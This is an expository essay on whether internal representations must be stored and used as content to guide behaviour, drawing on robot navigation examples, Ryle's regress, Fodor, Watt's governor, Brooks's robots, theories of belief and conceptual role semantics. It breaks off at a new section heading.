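# Internal representations that guide behaviour: must a system use them as stored content?

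## What it means for an internal state to guide behaviour

An internal representation is a state inside an animal, a person or a machine that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such states to explain how a rat finds its way through a maze or how a pedestrian gets out of the way of a cab, and engineers describe robots and neural networks in similar terms. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking the gold. Philosophers still disagree about how a state inside a head or a machine comes to be about anything outside it, and about how much behaviour depends on such states. Some researchers think that clever use of the body and its surroundings explains much of behaviour.

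### Three robots and a charging dock

Three robots wander around a large hall and return to a charging dock when their batteries run low. On an ordinary day they all reach it, and an onlooker would have trouble telling them apart.

The beacon follower steers towards a radio signal that the dock sends out, which gets stronger at close range. The robot compares the signal's strength at its left and right antennas, turns towards the stronger side, rolls forward a little and compares again, without keeping a record of anything.

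The dead reckoner does not use the signal. It counts the turns of its wheels, reads a compass, and after every short movement updates two numbers, its home vector, that give the distance and direction home. Suppose it travels 3 m east from the dock, then 4 m north. Its home vector is now (−3, −4), which means 3 m west and 4 m south, or √(3² + 4²) = 5 m in a straight line. To go home it steers along the vector, updating it along the way, until both numbers reach zero. Biologists call this method path integration when animals use it.

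A map-reading robot has a floor plan on a memory card, with its dock marked. It scans the walls with a laser, finds the place on the plan that matches the scan, and plots a route from there to the dock.

Now someone picks up each robot and sets it down 2 m further east. The dead reckoner's wheels do not turn in the air, so its vector stays at (−3, −4), although the true way home is now (−5, −4). It drives 3 m west and 4 m south and stops 2 m from the dock. The beacon follower still gets home, because the signal leads to the dock from the new spot too. The map reader also gets home, after a fresh scan. If someone moves the dock while the robots are out, the beacon follower still reaches it, but the other two drive to where the dock used to be.

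The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, which in the dead reckoner is the pattern of electric charge in two memory registers. Its content is that the dock lies 3 m west and 4 m south. The consumer is the part that takes in the vehicle and acts on it, in this case the steering routine. The error after the lift was a misrepresentation, since the vehicle was intact but its content was false. This explains both why the robot failed and why it stopped exactly where the dock would have been if the vector had been right.

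Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a similar robot that moves along a line to a power source. One register, r, tracks the robot's position, and another, t, tracks the location of the power source. The difference t − r drives the wheels, so the robot stops when the difference is zero. If noise corrupts r, the robot stops in the wrong place, and Shea explains this failure by misrepresentation at r, just as he explains success by correct representation. He also holds that if we treat vehicles as real parts of a system, we should expect an error to affect later stages of processing but not earlier ones. The lifted dead reckoner fits this prediction, since its steering goes wrong but its count of wheel turns remains accurate.

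The robots also differ in what they store. Stored content is held in a lasting vehicle and is available when the thing it represents is not affecting the system. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, and a representation of that fact may go into memory for Kai to recall later. An occurrent state, by contrast, is active now. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, illustrate the difference with Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and standing (stored but inactive) when she is thinking about something else.

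The map is clearly stored content, since it stays on the card even when the robot is off. The beacon follower has only occurrent states, because once the beacon is switched off, nothing in the robot carries any trace of where the dock is. The dead reckoner is harder to classify because its vector lasts for a single outing and changes with every turn of the wheels. But the vector counts as stored, since it persists while the dock has no effect on the robot.

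A system can work out things it does not store. The dead reckoner's registers hold −3 and −4, but the robot has to calculate the distance, 5. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe something similar in people, which they call tacit belief. Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet they would deny it at once, presumably because the answer follows easily from things they have stored.

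### Three claims about guidance

Explaining behaviour by an internal state may commit someone to up to three claims. The content claim is that a state must stand for something to guide behaviour. The storage claim adds that this content must be stored. The use claim is that the system must use the state as content, not merely be affected by it. The storage and use claims both presuppose content, but neither implies the other, since a system might use a fleeting reading without storing it or store content that it never consults.

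The beacon follower is evidence against the storage claim because it gets home reliably without storing anything about where the dock is. A defender could reply that the wiring that turns it towards the stronger signal is stored content, but then almost any lasting disposition would qualify and the claim would exclude very little.

Whether the beacon follower also counts against the content claim depends on how minimal a representation can be. The same dispute exists about how people catch a ball. A fielder might compute where the ball will land and go there. Martínez describes an alternative in which the fielder simply runs so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, and representations "play no meaningful role". Dienes and Perner, in *The Many Problems of Representation*, accept that the fielder need not represent the ball's path, but argue that the fielder still represents the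 angle of their own gaze. They call this representation "brutally minimal" and think the explanation fails without it. By their standard, the difference between the two antenna readings could represent which side the dock is on. The beacon follower is therefore stronger evidence against the storage claim than against the content claim.

So far, a state's content has seemed to exist before the steering routine acts on it. Rosenberg and Anderson's *Content and action* (2004) reverses this order. In their guidance theory, a state has its content because of the way it provides guidance for action, so the claim that a guiding state has content is close to true by definition. A reply, *Guidance, Selection, and Representation* (2009), objects that the theory cannot explain an important kind of perceptual misrepresentation, and it ties representation to the selection of actions instead. The two most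 developed families of theory consider more than guidance. Causal-role accounts base content on a state's causes, its effects and its links to other states, while teleosemantics bases it on what evolution, learning or training shaped the state to do.

### Weak and strong use

Much of the argument depends on which sense of "use" is meant. In the weak sense, a system uses a state if later processing depends on that state in ways that make sense given what the state stands for.

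An internal state can affect behaviour without guiding it. Suppose that the dead reckoner is 3 m east and 4 m north of the dock when a fault flips the sign of its first number, changing (−3, −4) to (3, −4). The robot drives 3 m east and 4 m south and stops 6 m east of the dock. A different fault jams its left wheel, and the robot goes round in circles. Both faults change the behaviour, but only the flipped sign does so through content, because the robot goes where the dock would be if (3, −4) were correct. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about frogs. A stroke might disturb a frog's snapping at prey, and so might stimulating the right neurons to make it hallucinate a worm, but only the hallucination works through what the neurons represent.

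In weak use, the consumer of a representation needs only a disposition to react to it, not an understanding of what it means. Honeybees that watch a nestmate's dance, for example, fly to the right place without working out what the dance means. Shea warns against imagining an inner reader who must look up the meaning of each representation before anything can happen, since that reader's own states would need a further reader, and so on without end.

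Still, something has to use the state. Tree rings record a tree's age, and a forester can read them, but Martínez points out that nothing in the tree does, so the rings represent nothing to the tree. By "user", Baker and colleagues mean just the process or entity that the representation feeds into and that performs the task in question. The user can be a whole animal or machine, one of its subsystems, or an outsider. An engineer who downloads the dead reckoner's wheel counts to study tyre wear is an outside user, and for that engineer the counts are about the tyres.

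In the strong sense of use, the system also treats the state as standing for something, for instance by registering when the state is wrong. The dead reckoner as described does not treat its vector this way. With the vector at (0, 0), it stays on bare floor even though no current arrives.

The robot could be repaired in two ways. A simple repair makes it drive in a widening spiral whenever it arrives and finds no current. It will then find the dock, but the spiral is one more reflex and does not change how the robot handles its vector. A more elaborate repair has the robot mark the vector as unreliable when it finds no current, measure the error once it reaches the dock, and give the vector less weight after long trips. This robot handles its vector as something that can be wrong. The two repaired robots might take the same path on a given trip, so observing one trip would not reveal which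 of them uses its vector in the strong sense.

Some philosophers apply a requirement of this sort to representation itself, holding that a state represents something for a system only if the system can detect errors in it. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that this condition is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that scientists propose to explain visual illusions. That seems right, since a visual system that keeps presenting two equal lines as unequal, however often the person measures them, looks like a clear case of misrepresentation. It is better to treat the strong sense as a possible further requirement on guidance, which a state could fail to meet and still have content.

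### Information, usefulness, format and use

Scientists often say that a state represents something without meaning that the system uses it, even in a weak sense. To clear up the resulting confusion, Baker and colleagues separate four aspects of representation, each of which can be present without the next: the state carries information, the information is useful, it is in a format the system can use, and the system actually uses it.

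A state carries information about something when the two depend on each other statistically. In Shea's version, one thing's being in state F carries information about another's being in state G when P(G|F) differs from P(G), that is, when learning F changes the probability of G. Claude Shannon's theory of information sums over all the states that the two things can be in. For a feature of the world X and an internal state R, the mutual information is

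I(X;R) = Σ p(x,r) log₂ [ p(x,r) / (p(x) p(r)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of values x and r. It is zero exactly when X and R are independent. Let X be whether the dock lies east or west of the robot, each half the time, and let R be the sign of the first number in the home vector. If the sign is always right, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is wrong one time in ten, the figure drops to about 0.53 bits.

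But if crossed wires make the sign wrong every time, the mutual information is again 1 bit, because an observer who knew about the wires could still read off the direction perfectly. The robot would still drive the wrong way on every trip. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person in prism glasses, who reaches to the wrong side of things although the visual system has lost no information about where they are. So information alone provides no standard for calling a state wrong.

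A state can carry information without being useful. The dead reckoner's chassis vibrates differently on carpet and tile, so a vibration sensor carries information about the floor, but that information doesn't help the robot get home. If the robot's job were to clean carpets, the same readings would be useful. Usefulness depends on the task, and people can describe the same machine as having quite different tasks.

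Useful information may still be in the wrong format for the process that needs it. Suppose the dead reckoner kept only a log of every wheel turn and compass reading since it left the dock. The log would fully determine the way home, but a steering routine that accepts two coordinates could not use it until another process had added up the entries. Baker and colleagues give the retina as a real example. Its signals contain information about the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to make that identity explicit.

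Finally, a system can hold useful information in a usable format without using it. If the beacon follower were given a copy of the dead reckoner's registers that only maintenance staff could read, the home vector would be accurate and ready for steering, but the robot would still follow the signal. Watching the registers as the robot drove home would not reveal this, because the numbers would shrink towards zero just as they do in the dead reckoner. Overwriting them would reveal it, because changing (−3, −4) to (−6, −4) would make the dead reckoner end up 3 m west of the dock but would not affect where the beacon follower went.

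Baker and colleagues group existing research into three levels, according to whether it treats representations as information, as usable or as used. They decline to rank the levels, partly because strictly requiring actual use would exclude states that matter for learning but do not yet affect behaviour. Someone who memorises a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored something that will guide their replies only after they have learned the language. The map reader's plan likewise does not affect behaviour until the battery first runs low. For questions about guidance, though, actual use has to be the standard, allowing for a delay between storing a state and acting on it. Actual use is also the hardest of the three to establish. When Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some said they thought about representations at a higher level than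 they published at, and nobody reported the reverse.

### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2 and the unit outputs 0. These outputs, called activations, change with each input to the network, while the weights persist. To set the weights, a training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower this error, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over many examples. Dienes and Perner count both activations and weights as possible representations.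 A pattern of activations may correspond to a present state of affairs, and a pattern of weights to lasting statistical structure in the world, though the weights can also misrepresent that structure.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each into a list of numbers, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run it on enormous amounts of existing text and adjust its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Developers then train it further on feedback, such as people's ratings of its answers or automatic tests of the programs it writes, which makes well-rated output more likely. In ordinary use the weights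 no longer change, so anything the model carries over from earlier in a conversation comes from the text it is processing and the activations computed from that text.

Researchers can often find activations in a language model that correlate with the meaning of what it is processing, for example by training a probe, a small model that reads a property off the activations. Baker and colleagues count such findings as evidence of usable information. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher has to change the activations, as with overwriting the robots' registers, and see whether the output changes as it should if the activations have their supposed content.

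## Arguments from behaviour without stored instructions

The beacon follower gets back to its dock without storing anything about where the dock is, but steering towards a signal takes no intelligence. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that even for activities that do take intelligence, such as chess and cookery, people's success cannot in general be explained by their consulting rules stored in their heads. His argument does not depend on any facts about the brain.

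### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked intellectualism, his name for the view that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers a proposition about how to act, such as a rule or maxim, and follows it. Suppose an intellectualist explains a chess player's good move by saying that the player thought of the maxim "castle before you attack". The player had to pick a maxim that suited the position, at a moment when it was useful, and see which move it favoured, and people can do this well or badly. If the player did it intelligently, then on the intellectualist's view they must also have considered a rule about which maxims suit which positions. Choosing and applying that rule would take intelligence too, so it would require another rule, and so on without end. The player could never move a piece. Ryle compares this to a world in which people can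 get money only by borrowing it, so nobody ever has any to lend. Since people do play chess, some intelligent acts must happen without the agent first consulting rules.

Ryle also describes a clever player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly. An intellectualist might answer that the opponent has learned the tips only by rote, or fails to think of the right one at the right time. But a player can think of the right tip at the right time and still not see how to apply it. Ryle thinks that calling the good player's knowledge "implicit" does not help either, because someone could have the same implicit knowledge and apply it foolishly.

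Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a parallel regress in logic. Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He expects the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, so Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It grants C, then asks for (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing down steps, a thousand and one so far, and the Tortoise has not accepted Z.

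Adding premises doesn't help Achilles, because the Tortoise never infers the conclusion from them. Similarly, if a computer's memory holds only A, B and "if A and B, then Z", it won't contain Z as a separate entry until some operation takes the three entries and writes Z.

Ryle's regress refutes the claim that every intelligent act depends on consulting a rule, but some acts may still depend on one. A novice cook reading from a recipe is following instructions, and Ryle agrees that rules are useful to learners. The regress also concerns instructions rather than facts. The dead reckoner's home vector gives the dock's location, and the steering routine uses it, so a system could store many facts without storing any instructions.

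Using facts also requires know-how. Ryle imagines someone who has learned the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list of road distances. This person can recite the list but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. Ryle calls this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". The distance is stored content that the person can recite but hardly use.

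Ryle held that skill requires more than reliable performance. Trainers can drill a circus seal to perform a complicated trick, and sergeants can drill a recruit to slope arms. But a recruit who learns to read maps learns to judge his own performance and correct his mistakes. This is close to use in the strong sense, except that the recruit monitors what he does and need not monitor any inner state.

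### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

If people can act intelligently without consulting rules, an observer cannot conclude that a rule produced someone's behaviour just because the behaviour matches it. Quine (1970) made this point in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* with a story about Danish schoolboys. Two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, pick out the same infinite set of correct sentences. One school teaches English by the first system and another by the second, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it, because guidance is a matter of cause and effect. For Quine, a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it. Apart from scraps of schoolwork, neither grammar guides native speakers,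 although both fit their speech.

The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one grammar over another that allows the same sentences. Asking speakers whether the first two or the last two words of a three-word phrase belong together would not settle it, since the linguist does not yet know what the question means. The evidence would have to come from speakers' other dispositions, such as which transformations of a sentence they make or accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says that most philosophers think Chomsky met this challenge, but argues that he did not.

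Quine's standard for guidance seems too strict for animals and machines, which could not meet it without a language to state rules in. But his demand for evidence is fair and can sometimes be met. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins 1986) compares two ways of repairing appliances. An expert follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice believes only that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out from this that the plug needs checking. Both check the plug, but Cummins expects the expert to be faster and the two to make different kinds of error. One could also tell them that today's appliances all run on batteries. Someone reasoning from beliefs about how appliances get power can drop the check at once, while a system that only executes the rule will keep looking for a plug.

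### A chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early", and that the tendency emerged from many other computations.

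Cummins, who calls the program CHESS, describes several ways it could bring its queen out too early without a stored instruction to do so. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other piece has a good enough move. If the routine that scores moves rewards aggression, few opening moves will score well, and the program will keep reaching the queen too soon, even though the order seems likely to keep her at home. The cause may also lie partly outside the program. If its plan for controlling the centre is weak, good opponents might threaten its knights so that only the queen can protect them. Cummins compares this to directions to his house such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". Nobody could work out the address from the words alone, because much of the information is in the streets.

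He also considers a version that does contain the line "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". He still denies that CHESS believes it should deploy the queen, because CHESS executes the line without representing it. A rubber band, he says, has the rule "if pulled then stretch" in the same degenerate sense. On an ordinary computer the line is stored in a file, but the software that runs CHESS reads that file, and CHESS itself does not. If engineers built the program into a circuit, CHESS would play the same way without the file. CHESS would believe the line only if it could use it as a premise in reasoning and revise it in light of evidence.

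The rubber band comparison makes CHESS look simpler than it is, because a rubber band keeps no record of anything. Cummins himself points out that CHESS builds a representation of the current position and stores it for later use. If someone changes that record to put a knight on the wrong square, CHESS will choose moves that would make sense if the knight were there. The versions without an explicit line about the queen have no single entry that an engineer could change to remove the habit. The engineer would have to alter how moves are scored, which would affect play throughout the game. Dennett's case therefore shows that a policy can guide behaviour without being stored as content, but not that behaviour can do without stored facts, because CHESS uses a stored board on every move.

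### Where Fodor stops the regress

Jerry Fodor, the main defender of the idea that thinking uses a sentence-like inner code, accepted that Ryle had found a serious problem. His earliest answer, in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), was a deliberately comic story about a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by reading instructions from a book and working a control panel. The little man is a placeholder for mechanisms that psychologists have yet to describe, and the instructions explain the behaviour. Stich and Nichols call this paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explanation by tacit knowledge, which people act on without having conscious access to it.

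Replacing the little man with another instruction-reader would restart the regress, so Fodor turned to computers in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. A programmer writes in a convenient language, and the computer translates each line into machine language, in which every instruction corresponds to a physical state of the machine. Engineers have built the circuits so that the state for "add these two numbers" causes the machine to add them. The machine needs no further instruction telling it how to carry out that one, so the regress stops. Dennett, reviewing the book, described this as a command to dig that goes "straight to the shovel", with no one in between to understand it and obey.

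The reply also gave Fodor an answer to Quine. Critics had said that if people can follow rules unconsciously, planets might as well be said to follow Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Fodor answered that an inner representation of the rule helps cause a rule-follower's behaviour, whereas no structure inside a planet encodes Kepler's laws and makes it orbit as it does. In principle, then, a scientist could tell whether a rule unconsciously guides behaviour or merely fits it by finding the encoded rule and showing that it helps cause the behaviour.

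But on this reply, not all guidance is stored. Fodor's machine performs its most basic operations because of how it is built, without stored instructions for them. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, reaches the same conclusion from the example of a manual that tells the reader to use a screwdriver. The reader must already know what a screwdriver is and how to turn one, and if that knowledge consisted of further instructions, the reader would need to know how to follow those too. The same point applies to AI agents that work from written notes, since an agent could use a note on how to read notes only if it could already read notes.

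If people can exercise some abilities without stored instructions, a critic may ask why they need them for the rest. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, present this challenge as a dilemma. Suppose people understand English by translating it into an inner language. Either they understand the inner language in the same way, which requires a third language and so on without end, or they understand it in some other way, which might also have worked for English. Fodor answered that people learn English but are born with the inner language. Laurence and Margolis object that this addresses learning but leaves the question about understanding unanswered.

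They respond by denying that the inner language was introduced only to explain English. Another reason to believe in it is that people's behaviour depends only loosely on what is in front of them, and they can reason about hypothetical cases and cope with new ones, which suggests that they combine inner symbols in new ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued in similar terms that there is good reason to think an inner language exists because the best psychological theories postulate one.

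Tanney (2009) argues in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science* that stopping the regress shows at most that inner rule-following is possible, and that Fodor still has to show that intelligent action needs it. She adds that he confuses rules with laws of nature. Unlike a law of nature, a rule of logic or a recipe can be broken, and a person who breaks it is wrong to do so. An adding circuit only follows laws of nature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she also argues that if a mechanism applies a rule automatically, calling the result intelligent leaves its success unexplained.

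Tanney is right that avoiding an infinite regress is not evidence for stored rules. Her demand for a standard of correctness is harder for Fodor to meet, because pointing to circuits does not supply one. Theories that tie content to what a mechanism evolved or learned to do are attempts to derive that standard from the mechanism's history. But Laurence and Margolis are also right that the regress alone does not show which abilities depend on stored content. Finding out whether shoe-tying does requires studying how people tie their shoes.

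### A steam engine and a can collector

Ryle's regress shows that some unstored know-how must exist. Other critics of inner representation have used working machines to try to show how much such know-how can achieve. Their favourite example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late 1780s to keep them at a steady speed. Gears connect the engine's flywheel to a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end, and they swing outwards as it turns faster. As the arms rise, a linkage closes the throttle valve a little, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. When the arms fall, the valve opens again.

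In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that cognition might be more like this governor than like a digital computer. An engineer could give the same job to a computer that measures the speed, compares it with a stored target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. The governor does not go through any such steps. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder described the process with differential equations that make no mention of representation. At a constant speed, and leaving friction and the pull of the linkage aside, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

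cos θ = g / (lω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. For half-metre arms, the angle is about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60 turns a minute.

An observer could therefore read the speed off the angle. Van Gelder accepted that the angle and speed correlate, but many things correlate without representing each other, and he thought that calling the angle a representation added nothing to the explanation. He also pointed out that the angle doesn't match the speed while the speed is changing, because the arms take time to move. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, since it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel probably had different conceptions of representation.

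In the weak sense of use, a system uses a state as a representation if its response makes sense given what that state would stand for. Suppose someone props the governor's arms up at 60° while the engine is running at 50 turns a minute. The valve closes to the position it would have at 60 turns, and the engine slows down unnecessarily. The valve's response makes sense if the arm angle stands for engine speed, so by this test Bechtel is right that the angle is a representation, and the lag van Gelder points to between engine speed and arm angle is a brief misrepresentation. But by the same test, a great many simple regulators also contain representations. Anyone who thinks this makes the test too easy to pass has a reason to side with van Gelder.

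Neither answer supports the claim that guidance requires storage. The angle of the arms is an occurrent state that varies with the engine's current speed. The computer would store the target speed as a number, but no separate part of the governor represents it. The target speed results from the length of the arms and the adjustment of the linkage. Calling that adjustment a stored target would stretch the idea of storage too far, as would saying the same of the beacon follower's wiring.

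Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar case around 1990 with robots that moved about in cluttered offices. Conventional robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks instead built his robots' control systems from simple layers, each connecting sensors to motors by a short path. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and higher layers added other activities, overriding those below when necessary.

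One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. The part of Herbert that found cans drove the robot until its arm faced one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. The stopped wheels replaced the stored message, "can ahead", that a conventional robot would have used. This method was quick and took little computation, but the arm would also start to reach if the wheels stopped for another reason.

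In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh counts the governor and Brooks's robots among the best-known examples of explanation without inner representation. He distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from such work. The weaker is that explanations of behaviour do not always have to mention representations, and the stronger is that it is always a mistake to ascribe content to processes inside the head. Raleigh defends the weaker conclusion, which is all the examples support, since the fact that a robot can navigate without a map does not show that the map reader's floor plan plays no part in guiding behaviour.

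### Absent and abstract things

Speed acts on the governor's arms the whole time, and a can reflects light into Herbert's sensors. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that such systems succeed because what matters is present and has a simple physical effect on them. They called a task "representation-hungry" if either condition fails. Some of these tasks concern things that are absent, that do not exist or that would happen only if something else did, as when someone plans next summer's holiday. In others, the things are present but their physical signs have little in common. A burglar who wants the valuables in a room has to treat a watch, a small painting and a sheet of old stamps alike, and ignore a convincing fake. Clark and Toribio concluded that such tasks call for inner states that stand in for what matters.

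To sort valuables, the burglar needs some inner state that the watch, the painting and the stamps all produce and the fake does not. This is a good reason to believe the state has content, but the state can be occurrent and disappear when the burglar looks away. Only the ability to produce it has to last, and Ryle's regress leaves open whether that ability consists of stored facts about antiques or a trained perceptual skill.

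There is a better case for storage when what someone does now depends on something that no longer affects them, because some lasting difference must connect the two. That difference need not be inside the head. A robot might pass a lamp on one side of a corridor and later have to turn to that side at a junction. It could store which side the lamp was on in a register. It could also drift towards the lamp, keep close to the wall on that side and follow the wall round the corner. The lamp would be out of sight by the time the robot reached the junction, and only the robot's position would carry the information.

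Such tricks suit tasks that involve tracking one simple thing. It is hard to see how a wall could help someone compare three job offers in cities they have never visited, and then change their mind on learning that one of the firms is about to move. The person has to think about several absent things separately, combine them in new ways, and revise their beliefs about one without changing the rest. Clark and Toribio's argument is strongest for tasks like this. It supports the claim that some behaviour depends on stored content, which is compatible with everything Ryle's regress proves.

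### Belief as a stored sentence or a pattern of dispositions

The two sides disagree most directly about storage in the case of belief, since people keep most of their beliefs while thinking of something else. In the 2023 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the representational view, on which someone who believes something has an inner representation with that content. In Fodor's version, the representation is like a sentence. A robot might believe that water is H₂O by storing a machine-language sentence with that content, but it must also be disposed to retrieve the sentence when it is relevant, draw conclusions from it and use it in planning. Ryle's list of road distances would fail this condition.

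Dispositionalists think belief depends on the pattern of behaviour, whatever produces it. Schwitzgebel illustrates the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Even if we know nothing about what is inside his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. On the traditional form of the view, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true, to agree when someone says it, and to show surprise if it turns out false.

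Such lists run into trouble because no belief leads to any particular behaviour by itself. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep rain off and want to stay dry. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might never have shown it. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist himself, allows the list to mention other mental states and to include private reactions, such as silently disapproving or feeling surprise. He also allows people to match the list only in part. In one of his examples, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed, and the next morning drives to the bridge out of habit. Schwitzgebel thinks that describing what Ben was and was not disposed to do describes his state of belief, with no need for a hidden fact about whether he believed the bridge was closed.

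Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum objected in 2018 that this view leaves out what psychologists want to explain. They hold that beliefs are relations to structured inner representations, and that psychologists discover what those relations are by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. For instance, people who are distracted while learning that a statement is false often remember it later as true. A dispositionalist can add this finding to the description of the pattern, but a theory on which the mind first stores the statement and then needs further effort to mark it as false would explain it. Similarly, a representationalist can say that Ben stored the news but failed to retrieve it, and can predict that a road sign on the way would remind him of it.

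This is a good argument about people if the psychology is correct. It does not show that the stored representations must be like sentences, and Schwitzgebel notes that some representationalists prefer maps. It also does not show that anything with a belief must store it as people do, a claim that the Rudolfo example puts in doubt.

Whether a machine has beliefs can depend on the theory of belief one accepts. Dennett holds that a system has a belief if ascribing that belief, along with others, captures a pattern in its behaviour that would be hard to predict from its design. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would then have beliefs, and his view does not require it to store a sentence about the queen. Cummins requires a representation that is available for reasoning and open to evidence, so he would allow CHESS at most some beliefs about where the pieces are. Schwitzgebel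 also ties belief to a pattern, but his pattern includes feelings, so a machine that did everything a believer does without feeling anything would match it only in part.

Suppose a language model names Paris when asked for the capital of France, corrects a user who writes Lyon, and sends a traveller who wants to visit the French parliament to Paris. A dispositionalist can count all three responses towards a belief that Paris is the capital without examining the model's internals. A representationalist needs to know whether the responses draw on one lasting state or on three unrelated ones. A single lasting state may have no location of its own, as in a small network from 1990 that stored all its propositions in the same weights.

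## Causal-role accounts of content

Even if researchers found that a single lasting state caused all three of the language model's answers about Paris, they would still have to explain what makes that state about Paris, since a list of numbers does not resemble a city. On a causal-role account, a state gets its content from what produces it, which other states it leads to, and how the system behaves as a result. The best-known version is conceptual role semantics, which Gilbert Harman, Hartry Field, Ned Block and other philosophers developed from the 1970s onwards. They took the idea that the meaning of a word is its use in a language and applied it to symbols inside a brain or a computer.

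### How a role gives a symbol its meaning

Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, distinguishes using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate. Someone who adds up a column of figures is using numerals without telling anyone anything. Harman thinks calculation is the basic use of symbols, and that concepts are symbols people use in this way when they think. The content of a concept depends on its role in perception, in reasoning and in decisions about what to do. Colour concepts depend heavily on perception, but also on reasoning. A person who sees a green fruit may conclude that it is unripe, and that the same patch of skin is not also red.

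Logical words are the easiest case. A symbol means "and", without anyone having to define it first, if anyone who accepts two thoughts is immediately ready to accept the thought formed by joining them with the symbol, and anyone who accepts the joint thought is ready to accept each part. Most whole beliefs have no settled role of this kind. Harman's example is the belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola, which hardly anyone has ever held. Its content comes from the roles of the concepts in it.

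Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes the role of "if". In his example, a brain stores sentences in an inner code, including FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" provided that this sentence interacts with others in the right way. When the brain also holds FELIX IS A CAT, it tends to write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. When it holds FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, it tends to write FELIX IS NOT A CAT. When the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to search for FELIX IS A CAT. By this standard, Carroll's Tortoise does not mean "if" when it says "if", because it accepts A, B and "if A and B, then Z" but has no tendency to accept Z.

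Only some of what a state causes counts towards its content. Block compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes only those effects of herring that bear on human dining. Likewise, a conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to reasoning, decisions and the like. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), Block adds that it includes what a state would do in circumstances that never arise. He supports the account with the vocabulary of Newton's mechanics. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" without using other words from the same group, and students learn these words by solving problems with them.

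### The role of the home vector

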